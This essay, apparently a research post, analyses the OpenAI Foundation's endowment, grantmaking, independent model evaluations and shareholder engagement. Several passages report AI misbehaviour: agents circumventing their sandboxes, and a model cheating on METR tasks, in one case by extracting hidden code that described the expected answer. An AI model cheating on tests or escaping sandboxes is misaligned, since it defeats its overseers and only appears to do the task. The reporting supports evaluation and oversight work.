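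The attorneys general partly filled this gap. Delaware's office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser to analyse the deal, according to Delaware News (2025). California's attorney general had the nonprofit's board state that the deal was fair and that the board had disclosed everything relevant, and relied on those statements in agreeing not to object.

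Moelis had no stake in OpenAI's fundraising, which makes Delaware's review stronger evidence of a fair price than the board's own vote. But Moelis's analysis does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't see what probability Moelis assigned to very large profits or whether it put any price on the control the nonprofit gave up. An attorney general's review can also keep a charity from selling for far too little and still not get it the best price available. In 2024, before either state had intervened, Horwitz worried that regulators might not even prevent a sale for far too little, because with sums like $150 billion "the law has a way of getting weak".

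## What an endowment of company shares can pay for

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it had more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot quotes. Nearly all of its $167 billion in assets is OpenAI shares and rights to shares, which the Foundation has to turn into cash before it can use them to pay a researcher's salary. It then has to find people worth funding and wait for them to produce something useful. If the aim is to change how a developer behaves, the developer also has to act on the results.

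### From shares to cash

The $167 billion is an estimate because OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange. Valuers rely heavily on the price that recent investors paid for a small part of the company. If the Foundation tried to sell its whole stake at once, it would almost certainly get less per share. Only $140.2 billion of the total is equity. The rest is share rights, which probably won't pay for any grants for many years.

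The value of the shares could also fall. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. If the Foundation promises a university $100 million and OpenAI's shares then halve in value, the Foundation has to sell twice as many shares to keep its promise.

The Foundation can raise cash by selling shares or by borrowing against them. Borrowing lets it keep the shares, but it must repay the loan even if OpenAI does badly, and lenders usually want more collateral when the share price drops. Selling may divert money from OpenAI, which is also looking for investors, and the directors who sit on both boards may be reluctant to compete with the company for buyers.

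But the Foundation doesn't need to sell much at its current rate of spending. To raise $1 billion at the year-end valuation, it would have to sell about 0.7% of its equity, or about 0.9% if buyers insisted on a 20% discount. So the difficulty of selling shares is a poor explanation for how little the Foundation has spent so far.

### How fast the Foundation spends

In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. It held its new stake for only the last two months of that year, so its grants can't fairly be compared with its year-end assets, of which they were a tiny fraction.

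The figures for 2026 are a better test. In March the OpenAI Foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site that summarised the Times report.

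| | Amount | Fraction of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Grants in 2025** | $41 million | 0.02% |
| **Commitments approved in eight months of 2026** | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| **A 5% annual payout** | $8.4 billion | 5% |
| **Pledge for curing diseases and AI resilience** | $25 billion, with no end date | 15% |

The 5% in the table comes from American tax law, which requires private foundations to spend roughly that fraction of their investment assets on charitable purposes each year. The rule exists to stop rich donors from taking a tax deduction and then leaving the money invested indefinitely. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend far less.

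The rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because it is not a private foundation for tax purposes. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, while a public charity has broader support or does charitable work itself. OpenAI's nonprofit began as a research laboratory with outside donors, so classifying it as a public charity made sense then. The classification fits less well now that almost all the Foundation's wealth comes from one company and its chair describes it as a grantmaker. The law lets the Foundation spend slowly, but it is fair to ask why it should be held to a lower standard than the Gates Foundation.

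At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to honour its $25 billion pledge, or longer if it kept funding other causes. If it spent 5% of its endowment each year, it could honour the pledge in about three years.

Part of the explanation is that the OpenAI Foundation is new. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026. In August it described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its work on diseases, had previously overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder. That is a large sum by the standards of philanthropy, but only about 2% of the $25 billion pledge.

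The Foundation has some reason to spend slowly. A charity that gives away billions in a hurry will waste some of them, and the Foundation's stake grew from about $130 billion to perhaps $190 billion in the five months after the restructuring. But the Foundation's mission makes waiting harder to defend. Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, money saved for the 2040s will come too late to affect how AGI arrives.

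### Where the grants go

The Foundation has announced the main programmes separately. Some of the amounts below may not be part of the $1 billion, and some may cover several years.

| Purpose | Announced amount |
|---|---|
| **Jobs and the economy** | $250 million |
| **AI resilience** | More than $130 million |
| **Alzheimer's and other diseases** | $100 million |
| **Community organisations** | $50 million |

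The largest figure comes from an interview in the newsletter Sources, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The smallest is for 163 local nonprofits, such as legal aid offices, arts organisations and newsrooms, that are exploring how to use AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the nonprofits may use any company's products, or none.

The Foundation's resilience programme includes research on making AI systems safe. It is led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who moved to the Foundation in March. When Zaremba described the programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the Foundation was still finalising the $130 million in grants, which cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

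The Foundation has not said how much each area gets. If the areas split the $130 million equally, model safety gets about $33 million, or 0.02% of the Foundation's assets. Even the full $130 million would be about half of what the Foundation set aside for jobs and the economy. The Foundation may well have approved more since then, but on the announced figures, AI safety in the narrow sense is a small part of its work.

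Zaremba argues for spreading the money. OpenAI's early team believed that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He now thinks alignment is "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through circuit breakers, wiring codes and independent testing bodies as well as better generators.

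The comparison is reasonable for biosecurity and cybersecurity, where society can prepare for misuse no matter who builds the model. It is less convincing for a system that its own developer can't control. A circuit breaker works because electricity doesn't look for a way around it, but OpenAI's agents spent weeks finding ways around their sandboxes.

### How much more the field can absorb

Other funders of AI safety research work on a much smaller scale. The Alignment Project, an international fund launched in July 2025, has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in late 2023 has just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Together, the two funds have about $45 million. The OpenAI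 Foundation would spend that much every two days if it paid out 5% of its endowment a year.

Some individual foundations have given far more than those funds, though Wiblin's remark that they struggled to give away a few billion dollars gives a rough idea of the limit. Much more money may come from Anthropic. Its Public Benefit Fund held shares worth about $70 billion at the offering price, and a 5% annual payout would be $3.5 billion. Anthropic's employees and co-founders also own shares, and some of them are likely to give to AI safety. It is too early to tell how much of this wealth will go to safety research, or how soon.

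The Alignment Project has announced its first 60 grantees. If they shared the whole £27 million equally, each would get about £450,000, or roughly $600,000. The Foundation would have to make about 14,000 grants of that size a year to spend $8.4 billion. Far fewer research groups than that are ready to do good work on AI safety, so they could not use all the money at that grant size.

More money will attract more people and pay for their training, but this takes time. Suppose that independent safety research can now use $200 million a year and that its capacity doubles every year, which would be very fast. It would still need more than five years before it could use $8.4 billion a year. Larger grants for computing power could shorten that time, since a single large experiment can cost as much as dozens of salaries. OpenAI says that research requiring frontier models and a lot of computing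 power is often difficult for independent researchers.

A rich foundation can pay for the computing power that researchers need, but it can't buy access to the newest models if their developers refuse to share them. If it uses higher salaries to hire safety researchers away from the developers, the field as a whole gains less than one would expect from the number of new grants.

The field's limited capacity to absorb money doesn't excuse spending only $33 million on model safety, if that is the right figure. The field can't absorb $8 billion next year, but it could surely absorb several hundred million. The limit matters more for the argument about price, because a charity that gives up control for $150 billion instead of $50 billion can't do three times as much safety research, at least for several years. Most of the extra money would have to be saved or spent on something else.

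### Work that needs no permission

A lot of useful work doesn't depend on any AI developer. Zaremba's biosecurity plans include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures that work against many pathogens. In cybersecurity, the Foundation wants to help organisations that can't afford strong defences. A hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its software is safer from criminals, whichever company's model they use.

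Money has an advantage over control here, because better air filters reduce the harm from every developer's models, not just OpenAI's. Someone who thinks misuse is the main danger, and that other developers will soon match OpenAI's capabilities, might reasonably prefer a large budget for defences to a veto.

Grants can also pay to train researchers, build tests that anyone can run on a public model, and investigate accidents. The evidence from these tests and investigations can affect developers indirectly, because customers and regulators read it. But it mostly arrives after a company has released the model.

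### What outside testers can't buy

Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. One example is the work of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters because a company whose models do much of its research might advance too quickly for anyone to check the results.

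Anthropic gave METR extensive access, including to confidential evidence. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

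METR had less time and access for its test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It could use the model for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement, and ran five tasks on it (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, but not whether the model was aligned or whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy.

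The agreement was unpaid, so METR had to cover its costs from elsewhere. A large donor could pay for more staff, which would let METR do more in the same ten days. Donations also help evaluators avoid depending on the companies they evaluate. But only Anthropic could have extended the ten days to thirty or agreed not to edit the summary.

OpenAI also decides what outsiders can do. It let METR (2026) test GPT-5.6 Sol in June, including a version without the usual safeguards, and read the model's unedited reasoning. METR found that the model cheated on its tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could publish this important finding only after OpenAI's communications and legal teams approved the post, and it had no power to delay the model's release.

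Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

OpenAI's pilot goes some way towards this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether models try to undermine the company's controls. They will be able to say publicly what conditions they worked under. Transluce researchers will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

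The staff for Apollo's project might cost about $2 million, if each full-time expert costs $1 million a year. The Foundation's commitments for 2026 could have paid for 500 such teams. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and each decides how many outsiders to let in, for how long and on what terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had started the pilot voluntarily but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

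The last step is getting the developer to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the projects may achieve little if the findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious problems. Such a procedure would help, but it still has to reach someone with the authority to stop the work.

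Outsiders have had some influence on access, at least. Researchers had argued for years that testing only finished models was inadequate, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading developers agreed to host embedded evaluators. Donors who had supported those researchers can claim some credit, but how much is unclear, because the Hugging Face incident, which had embarrassed OpenAI only two months earlier, may also have contributed to the agreement.

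The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can act on what the evaluators find. A grant for testing OpenAI's models is therefore more useful coming from the Foundation than from a donor without those powers. If the Foundation gave up control, its money would also be less useful.

### When a safety decision costs the endowment money

If the SSC delayed an important model and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the Foundation's $167 billion holding would lose about $8.4 billion, more than eight times what it committed in grants in 2026.

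A 5% fall would be a strong reaction to a short delay. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, it would be a loss of about $43 billion, or roughly ten months of revenue. Investors would have to expect OpenAI to lose many customers or face more delays. If they expected the delay to cost just one month's revenue, about $4 billion, the company's value would fall by 0.5% and the Foundation would lose around $800 million, which is still most of a year's grants.

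Under the mission-first rule, directors deciding on safety are supposed to ignore shareholders' interests, including the Foundation's. But the Foundation's grants also serve the mission. A director could argue that losing $8 billion for Alzheimer's research and biosecurity would harm the mission, and so oppose a delay without mentioning shareholders.

That argument would defeat the purpose of the rule. Almost any profitable decision would count as good for the mission, since about a quarter of the gain would go to the charity. The attorneys general could prevent this by stating that the directors must ignore the Foundation's own holdings in safety decisions.

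The conflict could also affect grants. A study showing that OpenAI's latest model is unsafe could cost the Foundation billions of dollars, so researchers who depend on its grants may hesitate to publish such a study. The Foundation might also give more money to researchers who find faults in competitors' models. It could reduce both problems by letting an independent committee choose the researchers and giving them several years of funding in advance.

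Not For Private Gain has raised a related concern about who pays. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft apparently contributed from company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid its own share, the Foundation's contribution just saved the company money. The sum may be small next to $167 billion, but the Foundation's directors have little reason to object to such arrangements when they also run the company. In the Foundation's favour, community grantees are free to choose other companies' products.

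### Selling shares to reduce the conflict

The Foundation could diversify its endowment, the usual remedy for concentration, by selling OpenAI shares and buying a broad range of other investments. If it sold half of its equity, a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $4.8 billion instead of $8.4 billion. If it sold all of its equity and kept only the share rights, the loss would be about $1.3 billion. Some of the conflict would remain, because a broad fund contains many companies that profit from AI, but one delayed model would hardly affect the fund's value.

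The Foundation's finances would also be better protected against OpenAI's failure. At present, its wealth would collapse after a disastrous accident with an OpenAI model, just when it might want to spend heavily on repairing the damage.

The Foundation could not sell $70 billion of shares at once. But Anthropic's public offering raised $93.5 billion, so investors can evidently buy AI shares on this scale. After OpenAI lists, its directors will often know about a delay before the public does, so insider-trading law will restrict when the Foundation can sell. A fixed schedule, agreed years in advance, would avoid most of this problem. It would also stop the directors from putting off a safety decision until after a sale.

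If the Foundation had diversified by selling half its stake at the restructuring, it would have received about $65 billion but missed a gain of around $30 billion by March 2026. A charity concerned with AI also has a respectable argument for holding AI shares, because they should be worth most if AI advances very quickly, which may be when the charity most needs money. But this argument supports owning shares in many AI companies better than it supports owning so much of one.

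Selling common stock, like dilution, would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. Suppose the Foundation owns 22% of the common stock and sells 6% of its holding each year, roughly what a 5% payout would require. After ten years it would own about 12%, even if OpenAI issued no new shares. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would then take about 76% of the other shareholders' votes, down from about 85%.

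A charity whose main power over safety comes from special rights seems to give up fairly little by selling common stock. A charity without such rights would give up more, since that stock would carry its only votes.

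## Voting shares and talking to management

A charity that has sold control of a developer may still own part of it, and a rich charity can buy shares in other developers. As an ordinary shareholder, it can talk to managers in private, put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, or campaign to replace some directors. Investors call this engagement. They have used it for decades to influence companies on pollution, working conditions and executive pay, so most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

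### What each method takes

| Method | Shares | Allies | Time | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private talks** | Any number, though a large holding gets more attention | Not essential, but very helpful | Typically about a year | A promise or a change of policy |
| **Proposal at the annual meeting** | A small holding | Holders of most of the votes | Up to a year or more until the next available meeting | Usually advice, which directors may ignore |
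| **Contest for board seats** | A small holding, plus money for a campaign | Holders of most of the votes | About six months in the best-known case | A vote in the board's decisions |

Most shareholders vote before the meeting, using a form that comes with the company's proxy statement, which lists the items for decision. A proposal left out of it has little chance of passing. Mutual funds and pension funds hold most shares, and many of them take advice from firms called proxy advisers, such as ISS and Glass Lewis. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that support differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended, although ISS may partly be recommending what investors already want.

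Shareholder proposals rarely win a majority. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) counted 622 proposals at about 3,000 large American companies in the first half of 2026. Those that reached a vote received 24% support on average, and only 30 won a majority. Proposals about governance, such as how shareholders elect directors, did best, while environmental and social proposals, the category closest to AI safety, did considerably worse.

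### How often engagement works

One large institutional investor contacted 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009 and kept records of the results. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises a study of these records by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li. The investor got what it wanted in 18% of 2,152 attempts. It succeeded in 24% of attempts on governance but only 13% of those on environmental and social matters. Successful attempts took a median of one year and an average of nearly a year and a half. Companies were more likely to agree if they worried about their reputation, had the capacity to make the change and had plenty of room to improve.

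A request to delay an AI model is more like the environmental requests, because the company bears the cost and most of the benefit goes to other people. A 13% chance of success after a year or more would be a poor substitute for a veto.

Investors succeed much more often when they work together. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026), in *Coordinated Engagements*, studied 31 joint projects organised by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international network of investors. Of the 1,077 engagements with results, 52.7% succeeded. The investor in the earlier study succeeded 45.2% of the time when it worked with others on environmental and social matters, but only 2.8% of the time when it worked alone. It may have found partners more easily for requests that were likely to succeed anyway, but the gap is very large.

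Having a lead investor, who does most of the work while others add their names, raised the success rate by 23 to 31 percentage points. PRI decided which projects would have leaders, so investors could not have volunteered to lead only the easy ones. But PRI introduced leaders partway through the period, and the change may have coincided with other improvements. Dimson and colleagues tested whether investors were getting better with practice and thought this unlikely to explain the result.

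A foundation would not need a $100 billion endowment to pay for the staff to lead such a coalition, but it would still need allies. The 224 investors in the PRI projects together managed $23 trillion, so even the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would have been less than 1% of the total.

### Would the companies have changed anyway?

These success rates are weak evidence of how much the investors achieved. Many of the PRI projects scored each company on its policies and disclosures and counted a higher score as a success. A company could raise its score by publishing a better policy without doing much differently. In one project on corporate climate lobbying, every engagement succeeded. Dimson and colleagues attribute this to worldwide support for limiting global warming, so some of those companies might have changed their positions without hearing from investors.

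Investors also choose which companies to ask and what to ask for. The companies in the PRI projects already had better environmental and social ratings than their peers. Fund managers attracted more money from clients after successful engagements, so they have a reason to ask for changes that companies were already planning.

A randomised experiment can separate what investors caused from what would have happened anyway. *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2025) describes one. In February 2022, the chief executive of a company that runs climate-focused stock indices wrote to the board chairs of 300 companies, picked at random from 1,227 that had no approved target for cutting emissions. The letter reminded them that, under a public rule, the indices would gradually drop companies without a target by 2030. Almost a year later, 63 of the 300 had set a target or promised to.

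Those 63 companies were 21% of the ones that received the letter, but 15.7% of the companies that received no letter had done the same. At that rate, about 47 of the 63 would have acted anyway, so the letter changed the decisions of about 16. Without a comparison group, an investor could have claimed credit for all 63, about four times as many as it had influenced.

The effect lasted, though. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024) reports that the letter raised the share of companies with a target or a promise by 6.4 percentage points within two years, and reduced reported emissions by about 18% after four years. The 18% reduction is surprisingly large if only about one company in sixteen changed its plans, so either the letter also affected other companies or the estimate is too high.

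The experiment is encouraging for investors who make modest requests backed by a credible threat. Institutions with more than $1 trillion in assets licensed the indices. The researchers counted even a promise to set a target as a success, and a company without an approved target had until 2030 before the indices dropped it entirely. But a developer about to launch a valuable model would have to give up revenue immediately if it agreed to a shareholder's request to wait.

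### Why voting can succeed where selling fails

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) makes the main theoretical case for keeping shares and voting them. In its model, a company causes harm *h* to the public and could prevent it at a cost *d*. Society is better off if the company prevents the harm whenever *h* is greater than *d*.

Selling shares is a weak way to push a company to change. If concerned investors sell, the price falls, and investors who care only about money buy the cheaper shares. *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), an earlier summary by the same economists, explains that these purchases partly offset the sales, so if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies change. Each investor also has little reason to sell. The model predicts that nobody will sell unless some investors care enough to pay most of the cost of preventing the harm themselves.

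A binding vote works differently because the majority's decision applies to everyone. Suppose a shareholder owns a fraction *s* of the company and gives other people's welfare a weight *w*, where 0 means complete selfishness and 1 means caring about others as much as oneself. The shareholder votes to prevent the harm if:

*w* × [*h* − (1 − *s*)*d*] > *s* × *d*

The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss. The left-hand side is the benefit to everyone else minus the other shareholders' losses, multiplied by how much the voter cares. When *s* is tiny, the voter's own loss almost disappears and the condition becomes *h* > *d*, provided *w* is above zero. A majority of slightly altruistic small shareholders would therefore make the right decision for society.

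Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on burning a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. An estimate made much later put the harm at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the chemical would have cost it $3.8 million. It would have voted for this only if it valued a dollar for other people at more than about 1.1 cents of its own money. A small investor with $500,000 spread across the stock market would have lost 19 cents. (The economists have no evidence that the family took part in the actual decision.)

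This is an unusual argument against large shareholders, whom economists generally like because they have a strong reason to watch managers. The argument may not apply to a charity. If a charity cares about the public as much as about its own budget, *w* is 1 and the condition again becomes *h* > *d*, however much of the company it owns. A charity whose directors are reluctant to lose grant money is more like the Bronfmans.

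In the model, everyone knows *h* and *d*. That is a reasonable simplification for a well-understood pollutant, but not for an unreleased AI model, because nobody can calculate the expected harm precisely and managers have most of the evidence. Shareholders who want to do the right thing could easily vote the wrong way.

It also assumes that the vote is binding and that most voters care at least a little about strangers. But most American shareholder proposals are advisory, and many votes belong to fund managers, who may believe that the law requires them to consider only their clients' financial interests. The outcome also depends on votes being spread among many shareholders. Broccardo and colleagues name Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes at Facebook, now Meta, as an obstacle.

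Someone must also pay to put the question to a vote. The economists suggest that a fund could do this to attract concerned investors, and a charity could do it too. Their DuPont example assumes that each proposal costs $1 million, so a large endowment could pay for thousands, though it could not make other shareholders vote for them.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, wrote to its board to demand a different strategy. The fund nominated four directors in January, and shareholders voted on May 26, 2021, according to CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board* (2021). Three of the four won seats on the twelve-member board, although Exxon's managers campaigned hard against them.

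Engine No. 1 had spent only $35 million on shares, so its own votes hardly mattered. Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) describes how large fund managers, public pension funds and proxy advisers backed its candidates. Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021) names BlackRock and State Street among the supporters and adds that Exxon's uneven financial performance helped. Engine No. 1 had argued that Exxon was failing its investors as well as the climate. A shareholder who wanted to delay a profitable AI model would find that argument harder to make, unless other investors expected the model to cause expensive lawsuits or drive customers away.

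The new directors do not seem to have turned Exxon away from fossil fuels. In May 2024 it completed a $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, another oil producer. Exxon's output in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region in Texas and New Mexico, had risen from the equivalent of 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the vote to 1.3 million, and the company expected 2 million by 2027. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the three directors went along with the purchase. A spokesman for Engine No. 1 said the world needed oil and gas in the short term.

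It is hard to call the vote a victory for the climate, though Exxon might have drilled even more without the three new directors. Three directors cannot outvote the other nine, and all twelve owe a duty to the company's shareholders. Oil prices rose after the vote, which made drilling more profitable and weakened the financial case that had won the seats. A charity that won a quarter of the seats on an AI developer's board in the same way would face the same difficulty whenever a risky release looked profitable.

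### How shareholders have voted on AI

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta account for most of the AI proposals that American shareholders have voted on. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that average support at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026, and some were very unpopular, such as one for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon, which got 0.001% support. The falling average therefore does not necessarily mean that investors worry less about AI.

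The official results at Alphabet and Meta include the votes of the founders, who hold a much larger share of the votes than of the company. Neither company publishes results by class of share, so outsiders can only estimate how independent shareholders voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that all 8.36 billion votes attached to Alphabet's Class B shares, which insiders mostly own, went against each shareholder proposal. The proposal about data used to train AI received 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast, or 12.2%. On that assumption, support excluding the Class B votes was 1.51 billion out of 4.01 billion, or 37.6%.

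corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, a blogger's analysis, makes a similar adjustment for Zuckerberg's votes. The table also includes results from PRI for Alphabet in 2025 and from the proposal's supporters for Microsoft.

| Company and year | What shareholders asked for | Total support | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet, 2026** | A report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
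| **Alphabet, 2026** | A report on misinformation made with AI | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| **Alphabet, 2026** | Formal responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| **Alphabet, 2025** | An assessment of AI-driven advertising's effect on human rights | 14.3% | No estimate |
| **Meta, 2026** | A report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| **Meta, 2026** | Action on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
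| **Amazon, 2026** | A report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% | No estimate |
| **Amazon, 2025** | The same report | 20.1% | No estimate |
| **Microsoft, 2025** | A report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services | Over 26% | No estimate |

In 2024, 56.3% of independent shareholders' votes at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet supported proposals for reports on misinformation from generative AI, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). The Meta proposal still failed because Zuckerberg's votes outweighed that majority.

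The Microsoft proposal will come to a vote again on December 8, 2026. It has 56 sponsors with more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Microsoft has no founder who can outvote everyone else, so the result will be a fairer measure of what investors want. But the proposal concerns how customers, including armed forces, use Microsoft's services, not when Microsoft releases models.

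Most of the proposals in the table are requests for a report, partly because investors are wary of overruling directors on how to run the business. None is a request for a company to hold back a model. Glass Lewis concluded that the proposals leave boards a lot of freedom to decide how to oversee AI.

Alphabet's board created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the 2026 proposal on the audit committee. Earlier pressure from shareholders may have encouraged the board to create it, but Alphabet may also have wanted the committee for its own reasons.

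### Shares that money cannot outvote

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A carries one vote per share, Class B ten, and Class C none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control just over half of all votes. If a charity bought every Class A share, it would have 41% of the votes, and the founders could still outvote it by voting together.

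Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta cannot end unequal voting rights without the founders' support. In 2026, a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote received 31.1% support, or an estimated 95.9% excluding Class B shares. A similar proposal at Meta, where Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, received 26.5%, or 85.2% excluding his shares.

Anthropic's listing likewise keeps public investors below half of the general votes, and OpenAI's common shareholders cannot elect its directors. Money would buy a shareholder more influence at Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes. But at Microsoft, that influence would apply to the company's own releases, not OpenAI's. To influence OpenAI through Microsoft, a shareholder would first have to persuade Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI but does not appoint its board.

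### American rules on shareholder proposals

Keeping proposals off the ballot is also becoming easier for American companies. Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, whether they agreed that it had legal grounds. On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they would not examine the company's reasons for most exclusions in the 2026 season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

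Amazon shows the difference this can make. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal and Meta none. Across the market, the number of proposals that reached a vote fell less sharply than the number filed.

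The SEC is moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027. Shareholders at other companies may have to rely on state law and each company's goodwill.

Shareholders who file proposals can also face lawsuits. In January 2024 Exxon asked a federal court in Texas to let it exclude a proposal for faster emissions cuts. The investors withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the case against them. A charity with a large endowment could afford to defend itself, an advantage over the religious orders and small funds that file many of these proposals.

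### An annual vote and a release decided in weeks

Alphabet published its 2026 proxy statement on April 24 and held its meeting on June 5. A shareholder who became alarmed about one of its models in May would have had to wait for the 2027 meeting to put forward a proposal. A 2025 proposal for Alphabet to report on AI data gave the company up to a year after the meeting to do so, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. On that timetable, a concern from May 2026 might not lead to a report until mid-2028, even if shareholders approved the proposal and the board chose to follow it.

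OpenAI released Astra only weeks after warning about the model's hacking ability. Even the contest at Exxon, which took about six months, would have been far too slow.

A private conversation is the only one of these methods that could happen in time to affect a risky release. A large shareholder might reach the chief executive within a day, but would first have to know that the release was coming. A listed company has good reason not to tell one investor about an important unreleased product, because that investor could trade on the information. Even if the shareholder does object in time, the chief executive can still go ahead with the release.

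Shareholders could partly get around the timing of votes by announcing a rule in advance, as the index company did. A charity might say that it will vote against the directors of any developer that releases a frontier model without independent testing, and ask other investors to join it. Managers would then have to consider the next election when deciding on a release. This could work at a company where directors might lose their seats, but Class B shares help protect Alphabet's directors. In 2026, John Hennessy, who chairs the board's governance committee, won an estimated 53.8% of the vote excluding Class B shares, but 85% in the official result.

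## Selling the shares and campaigning from outside

A charity that cannot outvote a developer's founders can sell its shares and explain why in public. It can also pay journalists, lawyers and campaigners to press the company from outside. Divestment, which means selling or refusing to buy shares because of what a company does, has had little effect on companies' finances, except where lenders took part. Some outside campaigns have helped change whole industries, but they took a decade or more.

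### How selling shares is supposed to work

When a charity sells its shares, another investor pays for them and the company loses no money. Divestment therefore has to work through the share price. If enough investors refuse to own a company, the others must hold more of it than they would like, and they will do so only at a lower price. A lower price means a higher expected return for the buyers. The company has to offer that same return to raise new money, so it is the company's cost of capital. When that cost rises, the company should give up some projects it would otherwise have funded.

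*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models this idea. Green investors refuse to own polluting companies. Other investors do not mind pollution but dislike risk, so the more of a polluter's shares they have to hold, the less they will pay for each one. Green investors will own a polluter again if it cleans up, and it does so when the cheaper capital is worth more than the cleanup costs. With realistic inputs, no polluter cleans up until green investors control more than 20% of all funds. At the time, they controlled at most 10%.

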